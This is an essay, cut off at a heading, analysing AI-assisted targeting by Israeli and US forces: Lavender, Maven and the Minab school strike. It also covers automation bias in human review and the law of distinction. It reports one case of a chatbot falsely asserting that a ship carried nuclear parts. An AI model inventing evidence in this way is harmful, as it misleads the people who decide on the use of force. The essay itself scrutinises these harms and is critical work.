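Mahmoud al-Basos was working for a British charity that was filming preparations for a Ramadan meal when two strikes hit the northern town of Beit Lahia on 15 March 2025, killing him and at least six others. The army said it had targeted terrorists, two of them operating a drone, and published a list of names and photographs. Al-Basos was not on the list, but it included a man with a similar name, whom the army called a Hamas terrorist "operating under journalistic cover". The Gaza Project found that this man had no direct link to al-Basos and had not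 died in the strike. Lavender also reportedly confused people with similar names, but in this case somebody may have made the mistake while compiling the list after the strike.

By the army's account, soldiers also fired at a camera in the attack on Nasser Hospital on 25 August 2025, which killed 22 people, including five journalists. The army's initial inquiry concluded that the target was a Hamas camera on the roof, but L'Orient Today's *Visual evidence upends Israel’s official story for deadly attack on Nasser hospital* (2025) reports that a Reuters analysis contradicts this. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the attack a "tragic mishap", but CPJ lists all five journalists as murdered.

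### Anas al-Sharif and the "Legitimization Cell"

The army said it meant to kill Anas al-Sharif, an Al Jazeera correspondent and one of the best-known reporters in Gaza. On 10 August 2025 it struck a media tent in Gaza City, killing him and five other journalists. It accused him of leading a Hamas cell, which he had denied.

The army had made the accusation ten months earlier, in October 2024, when it named him and five Al Jazeera colleagues as militants. It later released documents as evidence. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Legitimization Cell’*, the documents, which nobody has independently verified, show that he joined Hamas in 2013 and was active until he was injured in 2017. Even if they are authentic, they don't show that he had any role in the war that began six years later. The army may have other evidence that he led a cell, but it hasn't published anything conclusive.

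In July 2025 a video of al-Sharif crying while he reported on hunger in Gaza spread widely. The army's Arabic-language spokesman responded with three videos attacking him. Al-Sharif told CPJ that this was "a real-life threat", and CPJ said it feared for his life. After the strike, the army said that it had attacked a terrorist posing as a journalist. It also said that it does not intentionally harm journalists, and that it had used precision weapons and aerial observation to reduce the risk to civilians.

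This accusation of membership was public long before the strike. Phone data may have contributed to the army's secret file, but al-Sharif regularly reported on camera from Gaza City, so the army didn't need pattern-of-life analysis to learn who he was or where he worked.

Three intelligence sources told +972 that military intelligence had a team whose tasks included finding journalists it could link to Hamas. They called it the "Legitimization Cell" and said its purpose was public relations. When foreign media criticised Israel for killing journalists, one source said, there was an immediate push to find a journalist "who might not be so innocent". Two of the sources said the team once wrongly portrayed a reporter as a member of Hamas's military wing. Colleagues were excited by the claim that he was a journalist by day and a platoon commander by night. The army eventually realised that he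 really was a journalist and did not attack him.

After +972 published this, Israeli security officials confirmed that research teams had been set up to expose journalists who, they said, belonged to Hamas. The officials said the teams worked reliably and did not help select individual targets. That may be true, but if +972's sources are right, the team was looking for evidence for a conclusion it already wanted. Such a search can produce false accusations without any software. One document the army cited after killing Ismail al-Ghoul, another Al Jazeera reporter, dated his Hamas military rank to 2007, when he was ten years old.

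The National's *How (and why) Gaza has become the deadliest place in the world*, an analysis of 219 deaths up to August 2025, found that Israeli officials had described at least 99 of the dead as terrorists, explicitly or indirectly, and had linked at least 38 to Hamas. Some of the descriptions may have come only after the deaths, so the 99 is not a count of people the army killed because of an accusation.

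### Whether Lavender marked journalists

The Gaza Project looked for a link between journalists' deaths and Lavender. In its first round, 50 journalists spent four months investigating nearly 100 cases. Abreu, Delpuech and Layan (2024) reported in *Death from Above* that precision strikes, probably from drones, killed or wounded at least 18 media workers, four of whom were wearing press vests.

One of the strikes hit four reporters who had climbed a hill in northern Gaza on 22 January 2024 to find an internet signal. Al-Sharif was among them and suffered minor injuries. A former US drone operator recognised the sound of a drone in the video al-Sharif took afterwards, and judged from the damage that the missile was small. The army said it knew of no strike at those coordinates. This kind of evidence can identify the weapon, but not why it was used. A crew with a good camera might have seen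 a press vest, but we still wouldn't know whether they thought the wearer was a reporter or a militant in disguise.

A strike in Khan Younis in December 2023 killed three members of a Civil Defence rescue crew and fatally wounded Samer Abu Daqqa, an Al Jazeera cameraman who was travelling with them and wearing a press vest. The army did not say who it was trying to hit. Lavender reportedly marked some civil defence workers, so it could conceivably have flagged one of the crew, but no published evidence shows that it did.

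Abreu and colleagues write that Lavender has served as "a blueprint for signature drone strikes". Their sources support this for strikes in general but not for strikes on journalists. One intelligence source had no proof that Lavender had marked any journalist, but thought it possible. The same source knew of a case in which a journalist was "almost killed", which may be the case +972's sources later described. Another source said that a reporter in Gaza is likely to call Hamas officials and belong to Hamas WhatsApp groups, "so it makes sense that Lavender might label him as a Hamas militant", but knew of no instance. Several others knew of no list that officers could use to remove journalists from Lavender's results. The army repeated its denial that it uses AI to identify militants.

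Lavender probably listed some journalists by mistake, if the reported error rate is roughly right. In 2024 the Palestinian Journalists' Syndicate counted 140 journalists killed, which it said was 10% of Gaza's journalists, according to Democracy Now!, a US news programme. That implies Gaza had about 1,400 journalists. On the assumptions used earlier for Lavender, about one civilian man in 140 was on its list. If journalists were flagged at that rate, about ten would have been on it, and at five times that rate, about 50. These figures estimate how many journalists were listed, not how many were killed, and they can't show who was listed.

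The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none occurred, because the army has not published Lavender's output. The public record of US strikes contains no confirmed case either. Zaidan survived, and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American reporter, says US drones nearly killed him in Syria, but no published score or file shows why.

### What a death at home can prove

Many of the journalists killed in Gaza were at home. The National counts 219 killed, with 89 at home, 88 on assignment, and 91 with no details about the circumstances. These add up to 268, so the categories must overlap or some of the entries are wrong. In June 2024, the Gaza Project counted at least 40 killed at home.

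In *How Israel Used AI to Relentlessly Murder Palestinian Journalists and Their Families*, Worthington (2026), a British journalist known for his work on Guantánamo, argues that these deaths confirm that the army widely used "Where's Daddy?" specifically against journalists. The program alerts officers when a tracked person comes home. Worthington studied CPJ's information on the 68 Palestinian journalists Israel killed between October and December 2023. He found that most had died at home with their families, and concluded that the army had used the program on journalists almost daily.

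His argument also depends on two premises: that the army has such a program, which its officers have described, and that Israel is willing to treat journalists as militants. He writes that Israel regards anyone who works for a media outlet aligned with a militant faction, or who once had ties to one, as a terrorist it can kill. That is too sweeping to describe every strike, but the public accusations against Al Jazeera's reporters give it some support.

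The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the army was bombing so many homes in those months that many journalists would have died at home even if it had never tracked any of them. One officer had personally approved strikes on "hundreds" of houses belonging to alleged junior militants, according to testimony quoted in Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*. A reporter who lived upstairs from one of these men, or whose brother was one, could easily have died at home with his family.

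Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the journalists the army tracked and killed died at home, as did 65% of those it killed in other ways. If someone thought there was a 20% chance that the army had tracked a particular journalist, learning that he had died at home should raise it only to about 24%. A long list of such deaths wouldn't show that the army had tracked the journalists, since we would expect many of them to die at home either way. It would help to know whether journalists died at home more often than other men of the same age in the same neighbourhoods.

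If Gaza had 1,400 journalists, the 40 killed at home were about 2.9% of them. By then the war had killed more than 37,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people, or about 1.6%, in all locations. On this very rough comparison, journalists seem to have been more likely to be killed at home than the average Gazan was to be killed anywhere. But the average includes children, and men may have died at home more often than the population as a whole. The list of dead journalists at that time also included some of the fighters whom CPJ later removed. The difference is worth investigating but is too small and uncertain to show that the army tracked journalists.

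The kind of damage can reveal more about a strike's target than the location does. The day after the strike on Dahdouh and Thuraya, a guest on Democracy Now! said that at least 74 journalists had died at home in strikes that hit their own flats, sometimes on the fifth or sixth floor of a large block, with little or no damage to neighbouring flats. The total is higher than Worthington's 68, so it must come from a broader list than CPJ's. If the description is accurate, the target was probably somebody in each flat, but it could have been a relative rather than the journalist.

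However, hitting a single flat takes a precise weapon, and the army reportedly used unguided bombs on Lavender's junior targets. Such a strike therefore suggests that the army considered the target more important or had chosen him in some other way.

The army reportedly began to rely on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, so the lists are unlikely to explain the deaths of journalists before then. Officers were already using tracking programs in those first weeks, but to find people they had selected by other means.

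The army's records would show whether the journalist was the intended target at any of these houses. If he was, an entry in "Where's Daddy?" would show how the army found him but not why it was looking for him. His name might have come from Lavender, from an accusation like the one against al-Sharif, or from an officer who wanted more targets.

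## Positive identification: what human review adds

The US and Israeli militaries both say that people, not software, decide whom to attack. In US forces, those people must first have positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that a proposed target is lawful. They can have it without knowing a person's name, but they must be reasonably certain of the person's role or conduct or, for a building, of its use. US rules don't express this certainty as a percentage, so two officers can disagree about the same video without either breaking a rule.

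A reviewer makes a list more accurate only by rejecting wrong flags at a higher rate than correct ones. Suppose 10% of the people on a list are civilians, and a reviewer approves 95% of the militants and 90% of the civilians. Civilians would still make up 9.5% of the approved list. If a second reviewer approved the same share of militants but only 20% of the civilians, the civilian share would fall to 2.3%. But the two reviewers would look similar to their commander, since the first approves about 95% of all names and the second about 88%. To tell them apart, an army could slip the files of known civilians into the queue and count how many each reviewer approves. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target would probably have approved nearly all of these files.

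### Knowing the answer in advance

A check is independent of a flag when whatever caused a mistaken flag doesn't also lead the reviewer to approve it. Rereading the phone records behind a flag is not an independent check. Reviewing new evidence may not be independent either if the reviewer already knows about the flag.

This happens because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, tested it on 306 US police officers in a shooting simulator. They confronted a man who pulled a phone from his pocket. When the dispatcher had not mentioned an object, 28% of the officers shot him, compared with 62% when the dispatcher had said he was holding a gun and 6% when the dispatcher had said it was a phone. Although the officers were looking straight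 at the man, those told he had a gun were about ten times as likely to shoot him as those told he had a phone.

Context can also mislead experts who have plenty of time. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match years earlier, and said they were the prints from a notorious FBI misidentification. Four of the five no longer called them a match. The prints had not changed, so only the story could have changed their judgments, though five people are too few to give a reliable rate.

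Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw images of possible drone targets marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say how one of them had been marked. A robot also gave an answer, which was chosen at random. When its answer differed from theirs, participants changed their answers in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They were not soldiers and couldn't look at the image again, so a real analyst may do better.

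Radiologists make the same mistake, even though they can keep looking at the image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% and 46%.

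Training may not fix this quickly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. A short course could therefore make soldiers who are new to AI more likely to over-trust it.

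### Kabul, 29 August 2021

People can make these mistakes without AI. On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US intelligence expected another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August, drones followed a white Corolla for about eight hours before one fired a missile at it.

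The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer at Nutrition and Education International, a US charity. *In U.S. Drone Strike, Evidence Suggests No ISIS Bomb* (Aikins et al., 2021), published in the New York Times, reconstructs his day from interviews and the charity's security camera footage. The right-hand column below is based on US officials' statements about the surveillance.

| Time | What Ahmadi was doing | How US observers read it |
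|---|---|---|
| About 9:00 | Leaving home, then collecting two colleagues and his director's laptop | A car of the expected type near a suspected safe house |
| 9:35 | Arriving at the charity's office | One of several stops by a suspect car |
| Late morning to 14:00 | Driving colleagues to a police station to ask the Taliban for permission to hand out food | Men getting in and out at several places |
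| 14:35 | Filling containers with water, because deliveries to his neighbourhood had stopped | Later, men carefully loading heavy packages that might be explosives |
| About 16:50 | Pulling into the courtyard at home, where children came to meet him | One adult man greeting the driver, and no civilians |

The missile hit at 16:53 and killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and in November 2021 blamed confirmation bias, errors in carrying out the strike and breakdowns in communication. He said that observers had seen a computer bag change hands and thought it held explosives, and that US forces never found the Corolla they were supposed to be following. The video showed a child about two minutes before the strike, though Said thought only a viewer looking for one would have noticed.

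White Corollas were among the most common cars in Kabul, so the match was weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city had 30,000 of them and one carried a bomb. Suppose also that the observers saw eight independent events, each 1.2 times as likely if the driver was the bomber as if he was not. Together, these events would raise the chance that they had the right car from 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 7,000. But if the observers misread each event slightly, as three times as likely for the bomber, they would put the chance at about 18%, and an ordinary day of errands would look alarming.

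General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, said that more than 60 pieces of intelligence had pointed to an imminent attack. That intelligence may well have been right about the attack, but it wasn't evidence that Ahmadi was involved. After the strike, officials cited a second explosion as a sign that the car had contained a bomb, but they later thought that a propane tank had probably caused it.

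No public account describes AI being used to choose the car. The observers, like the drone crew in Uruzgan in 2010, made the same inference by eye that SKYNET made from phone records. An army that replaces its software with people will therefore still mistake civilians for militants, though probably fewer of them, because human observers can't track millions of people at once.

Sami Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how crews check for civilians. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. It created specialist teams and called for people who would challenge the assumptions behind a strike.

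### A vehicle at Barisha

Maven's part in one strike that killed civilians became public only this year, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha, and most of the surveillance aircraft were watching it. According to Shabibi, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

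Three farm labourers were inside, on their way home from an olive press. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, opened after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR.

As far as anyone has reported, the software correctly detected a vehicle. A person then had to judge what the people in it were doing, at night and during a raid. Commanders whose troops are under threat have good reason to want such alerts, but without this one, people might not have considered the vehicle at all. Software that detects more objects gives people more decisions to make, and this can happen when they have the least time to make them.

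US officials have linked Maven to few other strikes. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said it had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq. Airwars identified one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, the US military first judged it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died, then confirmed one man's death and sent his family a condolence letter. These admissions show that a strike with AI-assisted targeting killed a civilian, but not whether the software contributed to the mistake.

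### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The error should have been much easier to catch than one based on a person's movements, because the target was a fixed site.

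The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), one of Iran's armed forces. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). US databases still listed it as a military site after that. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

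At least one US analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who planned the strike never saw the remarks, so this independent check had no effect.

CNN's sources said that alerts in the target databases also warned planners that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If much of the target list carried the same warning, commanders would have struggled to tell the school from an entry that was old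 but still correct. Analysts could have checked a recent image of each site, but that would have taken time.

Bloomberg's sources, whom Torpey cites, described a different failure. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, expecting it to flag stale records and contradictions. It is unclear why they expected this. The site was entered in Maven as an IRGC facility, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Users seem to have assumed that the record was sound because the software didn't flag a problem. The laboratory experiments didn't test this form of automation bias, in which users trust a check that the software may never have made.

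Officials initially told The New York Times (2026) in March that the error was probably a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Sources for The Washington Post (2026) also suspected an intelligence error on the target list. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's, because the record was wrong long before anyone loaded it into Maven. The software then helped cut target-list work from hours to minutes, which left people less time to find the mistake.

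Most of the staff who might have found it had gone. According to Torpey, the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the school before the launch. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken Central Command's one remaining specialist about a week of nonstop work. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI may pick targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

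Almost all of this comes from anonymous officials, so it is hard to say how much each failure contributed. The investigator submitted a report in April, but in October the Pentagon still planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike by early July. They also said Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders still launching strikes. A US official said the internal investigation was meant to replace the usual review. Either way, other commanders had little chance to learn from the mistake while the war continued.

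### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more or less common. Airwars tried a broader comparison in November 2026, using its records of alleged US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. The table gives the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), with deaths per strike calculated from them.

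| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. If strikes had been as deadly on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. On that basis, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and the other 19 from strikes being deadlier.

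The evidence that strikes became less discriminating is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. The rise in the number of strikes is much too large to be chance, but several things besides Maven could explain it.

The most important other possible cause is a change in the rules. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. The looser rules had applied for about nine months of the "before" period, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two causes. Monthly figures would help, because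 the rules would be the more likely cause if civilian deaths jumped in the spring of 2017, and Maven would be if they jumped after December.

The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad inclusion criteria can lead trackers to attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Official figures can instead be too low. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, while the US military has confirmed five.

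One strike after Maven's arrival shows why the official count is so low. In 2018 US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, but the dead included a woman and a child. The Intercept (2019) reports that the command took a year to admit this. The military's investigation acknowledged both deaths but found that the strike had followed standard procedures, according to The Intercept (2023). Nobody has said whether Maven was involved. But if crews can follow the procedures and still kill a woman and child they had counted as terrorists, following the procedures is weak evidence that they identified the targets correctly.

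In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either. Shabibi concedes that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

### Safeguards before a strike

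A second source is most useful when it comes from someone who hasn't seen the flag. At Minab, a child's drawing of the school, posted on the school's website, would have been better evidence than more copies of the database entry. An army can create some of this independence by having one analyst describe a video before learning whom it supposedly shows. In Kabul, an analyst who wrote "men filling containers from a hose" would have given the commander an alternative to "men loading heavy packages". This takes extra staff and a few minutes, which a force may not have if an attack really is imminent.

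Longer observation can reinforce a mistaken identification. Suppose each ordinary errand has a 10% chance of looking suspicious. After 20 errands, there is an 88% chance that at least one has looked suspicious, and observers who remember only the suspicious ones will grow more certain the longer they watch. But longer observation helps if observers decide beforehand what evidence would clear the target. For Ahmadi, that evidence could have been a day spent at an aid organisation's office, or children running to his car. Observing a house for a night also shows who lives there, which matters even when the target is a militant.

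Armed forces keep no-strike lists of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites. A list works only if it is current and the person about to fire consults it. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without the list loaded. A minute before firing, they sent the coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list, but nobody there noticed that they matched the hospital's. Software could compare the coordinates instantly, so this is one of the simplest errors for it to prevent. It can do much less to protect a reporter or an aid worker, whose location changes by the hour.

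Aid organisations try to protect travelling staff by telling the military where they will be. World Central Kitchen, a US charity, did this before its staff travelled through central Gaza on 1 April 2024. They had escorted food trucks to a warehouse and were leaving in three cars when an Israeli drone hit one car after another over about four minutes. Survivors of the first strike moved to the second car before it was hit. The strikes killed all seven aid workers.

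The Israeli military's inquiry found that the drone operators had seen a gunman on one of the trucks and believed that Hamas had taken over the convoy. They then thought they saw an armed man get into a car, but he was probably carrying a bag. The charity's logo was on the cars' roofs, but the drone's camera couldn't pick it up at night. The charity had coordinated its plans with the army, but officers had not read messages saying that the workers would leave in cars instead of trucks. Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal whom the Australian government sent to examine the case, found that the convoy's locally hired guards had been armed. That made the operators' first suspicion more understandable, but armed guards are common on aid convoys where people are looting food.

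The charity had given the army the right information, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. The suspicion of a hijacking also made it easier for operators to disregard the coordination, because an operator who thinks militants have seized an aid convoy will still expect to see it on its approved route. Shared coordinates protect people only if operators have to look them up before firing and call the convoy when something seems wrong. Journalists may also hesitate to share their coordinates, because that could expose their sources.

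### Whether AI can reduce these errors

The best argument for AI is that it can detect what tired or hurried people miss. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) developed this argument in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a report for the US defence research organisation CNA. They proposed software that would warn a crew that a civilian has entered the area, that the scene has changed since someone estimated the likely damage, or that the vehicle they are following is no longer the one they started with. It could also look for symbols such as a red cross. A program checking every frame for children might have detected the one in Kabul two minutes before the missile hit. Because these tools are designed to find reasons not to attack, they could counteract confirmation bias instead of adding to it.

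There is some evidence for this from Minab. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features have already caught some anomalies. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a similar proposal to compare target records automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person. The school was on Google Maps, so this check would probably have flagged it. But nobody has published how many errors Palantir's new features find or miss, and commanders could bypass the new warnings as they reportedly bypassed the earlier ones.

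Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Manson reports that the first models sometimes scored below 10% in unfamiliar terrain. Computer vision has improved since, so current models may do much better. But these tests measured whether the software could recognise objects such as vehicles, and even perfect recognition would not have shown what Ahmadi was doing in his car in Kabul.

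*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and software together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding software tended to help when people were better at the task, but adding people when the software was better tended to make the results worse, presumably because they overruled it at the wrong times. A human reviewer is therefore most useful for questions that people answer better, such as whether a man has an innocent reason to visit a commander, provided the reviewer has relevant evidence.

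Newer AI systems can also read reports and explain their conclusions, which might help a reviewer find the weak step in an argument, but they can invent evidence too. According to Torpey, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely indicated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded the ship. A reviewer who had asked for the original intelligence report behind that claim would have found that none existed.

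## Doubt: how much certainty the law requires before an attack

A reviewer can rarely be sure that a flagged person is a militant, and the law of war doesn't require certainty. It requires attackers to check what they reasonably can, and to treat the person as a civilian if too much doubt remains. No treaty specifies how much doubt is too much, so lawyers disagree about what an officer may do when a high score is almost the only evidence.

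### The rules

The most basic rule is distinction. Article 48 of the First Additional Protocol requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". An attacker therefore has to establish that the person targeted is either a fighter or taking part in the fighting at the time.

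The Protocol doesn't define direct participation. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a test with three criteria, all of which an act must meet (Saito and Godsoe, 2026, *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*). The act must be likely to harm one side militarily, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, usually in a single causal step, and it must be designed to help one side at the other's expense. Phone records would look the same whether a visitor interviewed a commander, which meets none of the criteria, or told him where a patrol would pass so that his men could ambush it, which probably meets all three.

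Lawyers also disagree about who counts as a fighter. The ICRC counts only people with a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves fighting. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) explains that this generally excludes people who support an armed group in ways that would make them targets if they did the same work in a state's army, and that the US approach is broader. Membership is hard to establish under either approach. The Reiss Center on Law and Security notes that armed groups have no formal equivalent of enlistment and their members may wear no uniform, so states look at what people do for the group.

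This disagreement can change a system's error rate even when its output stays the same. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, of whom 600 fight for a group, 300 only drive or cook for it, and 100 have no role in it. If the definition of a member includes the drivers and cooks, 10% of the flags are wrong, compared with 40% under the ICRC's definition, which excludes them.

Article 50 requires attackers to presume that anyone whose status is uncertain is a civilian. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for homes, schools and places of worship.

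Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Feasible means practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account, so an army may consider how much a check would delay an attack or endanger its troops. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty covers every stage at which a mistake could kill a civilian. These include deciding which groups are lawful targets, choosing the software and the features it uses, classifying each person, and finding that person. NATO made a mistake in finding its target in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building.

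Under Article 79, journalists keep their protection as civilians as long as they do nothing to undermine that status. They may carry an official identity card, but their protection doesn't depend on it. The article gives them no more protection than other civilians have, so a reporter who takes part in an ambush is a lawful target while doing so.

Press organisations protested against the Pentagon's Law of War Manual after it appeared in 2015. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to the DoD Law of War Manual* records that the Pentagon substantially revised the section on journalists after hearing from the news media. According to Next TV's *DOD Revises War Manual to Clarify Journalist Status*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the removal of passages about spying and censorship, and the clarification that journalists are protected civilians.

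### Treaty, custom and the US manual

The Protocol binds 174 states, but neither the United States nor Israel has joined it. It also mainly covers wars between states, and many of the strikes in Gaza, Pakistan and Somalia targeted armed groups. These states and conflicts therefore fall largely under customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding.

Distinction is part of customary law, and so is the rule on direct participation, which Israel's Supreme Court accepted in 2006. Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets is probably customary too, in every kind of armed conflict. The presumption of civilian status is more contested. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated it as custom in 2004, but the US manual of 2015 stated that no such presumption existed.

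*The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, an article by Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts on West Point's Articles of War blog, quotes the manual's reasoning. The manual argued that a presumption of civilian status would demand more certainty than "the realities of war" allow, but it still prohibited attacks on civilians based on merely hypothetical or speculative ideas about their status.

On 31 July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position, telling commanders in a revised Law of War Manual to presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are lawful targets. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. She added that the law still lets commanders act "at the speed of relevance".

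The new wording is less strict than Article 50 appears to be. Under the manual, forces may attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they act in good faith and take feasible steps to verify the target. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, defends this standard in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023). He argues that the Protocol's drafters never intended every doubt to rule out an attack, and that such a rule would contradict how states have always fought.

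Some military lawyers objected to the change. One who used to advise commanders wrote in Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* that there is almost always some doubt, so a lawyer who tells a commander to presume that someone is a civilian should be able to say how much certainty would overcome the presumption. The manual doesn't specify this. Articles of War's *Redefining Doubt* proposed a different wording. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, also found the changes significant but confusing to implement.

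The effect of a vague standard depends heavily on the people who apply it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. It accuses his department of deliberately weakening the safeguards that keep US forces within the law.

### The argument against attacking on a score

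The argument that a movement-based score cannot by itself justify an attack has five steps:

1. An army may attack a person only for being a fighter or for taking a direct part in hostilities.
2. The score measures how closely a person's records resemble those of known militants.
3. A person can resemble militants without belonging to their group or taking part in the fighting.
4. A high score therefore doesn't establish what the law asks about.
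5. An officer who has only the score has not verified the target, and must presume that the person is a civilian.

Israel's and the NSA's own presentations support this description of the score, since both refer to ranking people by their similarity to known cases. In his interview with Woodcock, Rehak likewise called Lavender's output a statistical "likeness". Ahmad Zaidan's work shows how a reporter can resemble a courier. The dispute is over whether a score based on likeness therefore falls short of proof.

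Andersin (2025) argues in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* that software can find correlations, but whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities is a qualitative question that depends on context and intentions. Lavender's output doesn't classify anyone's legal status, so its users have to do that themselves. She also cites a 2021 report that the Israeli military lacked data for training its software on what is *not* a target. The law starts from the presumption that a person is a civilian, but software trained without such data would have no examples of confirmed civilians to learn from.

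#### A uniform is also a proxy

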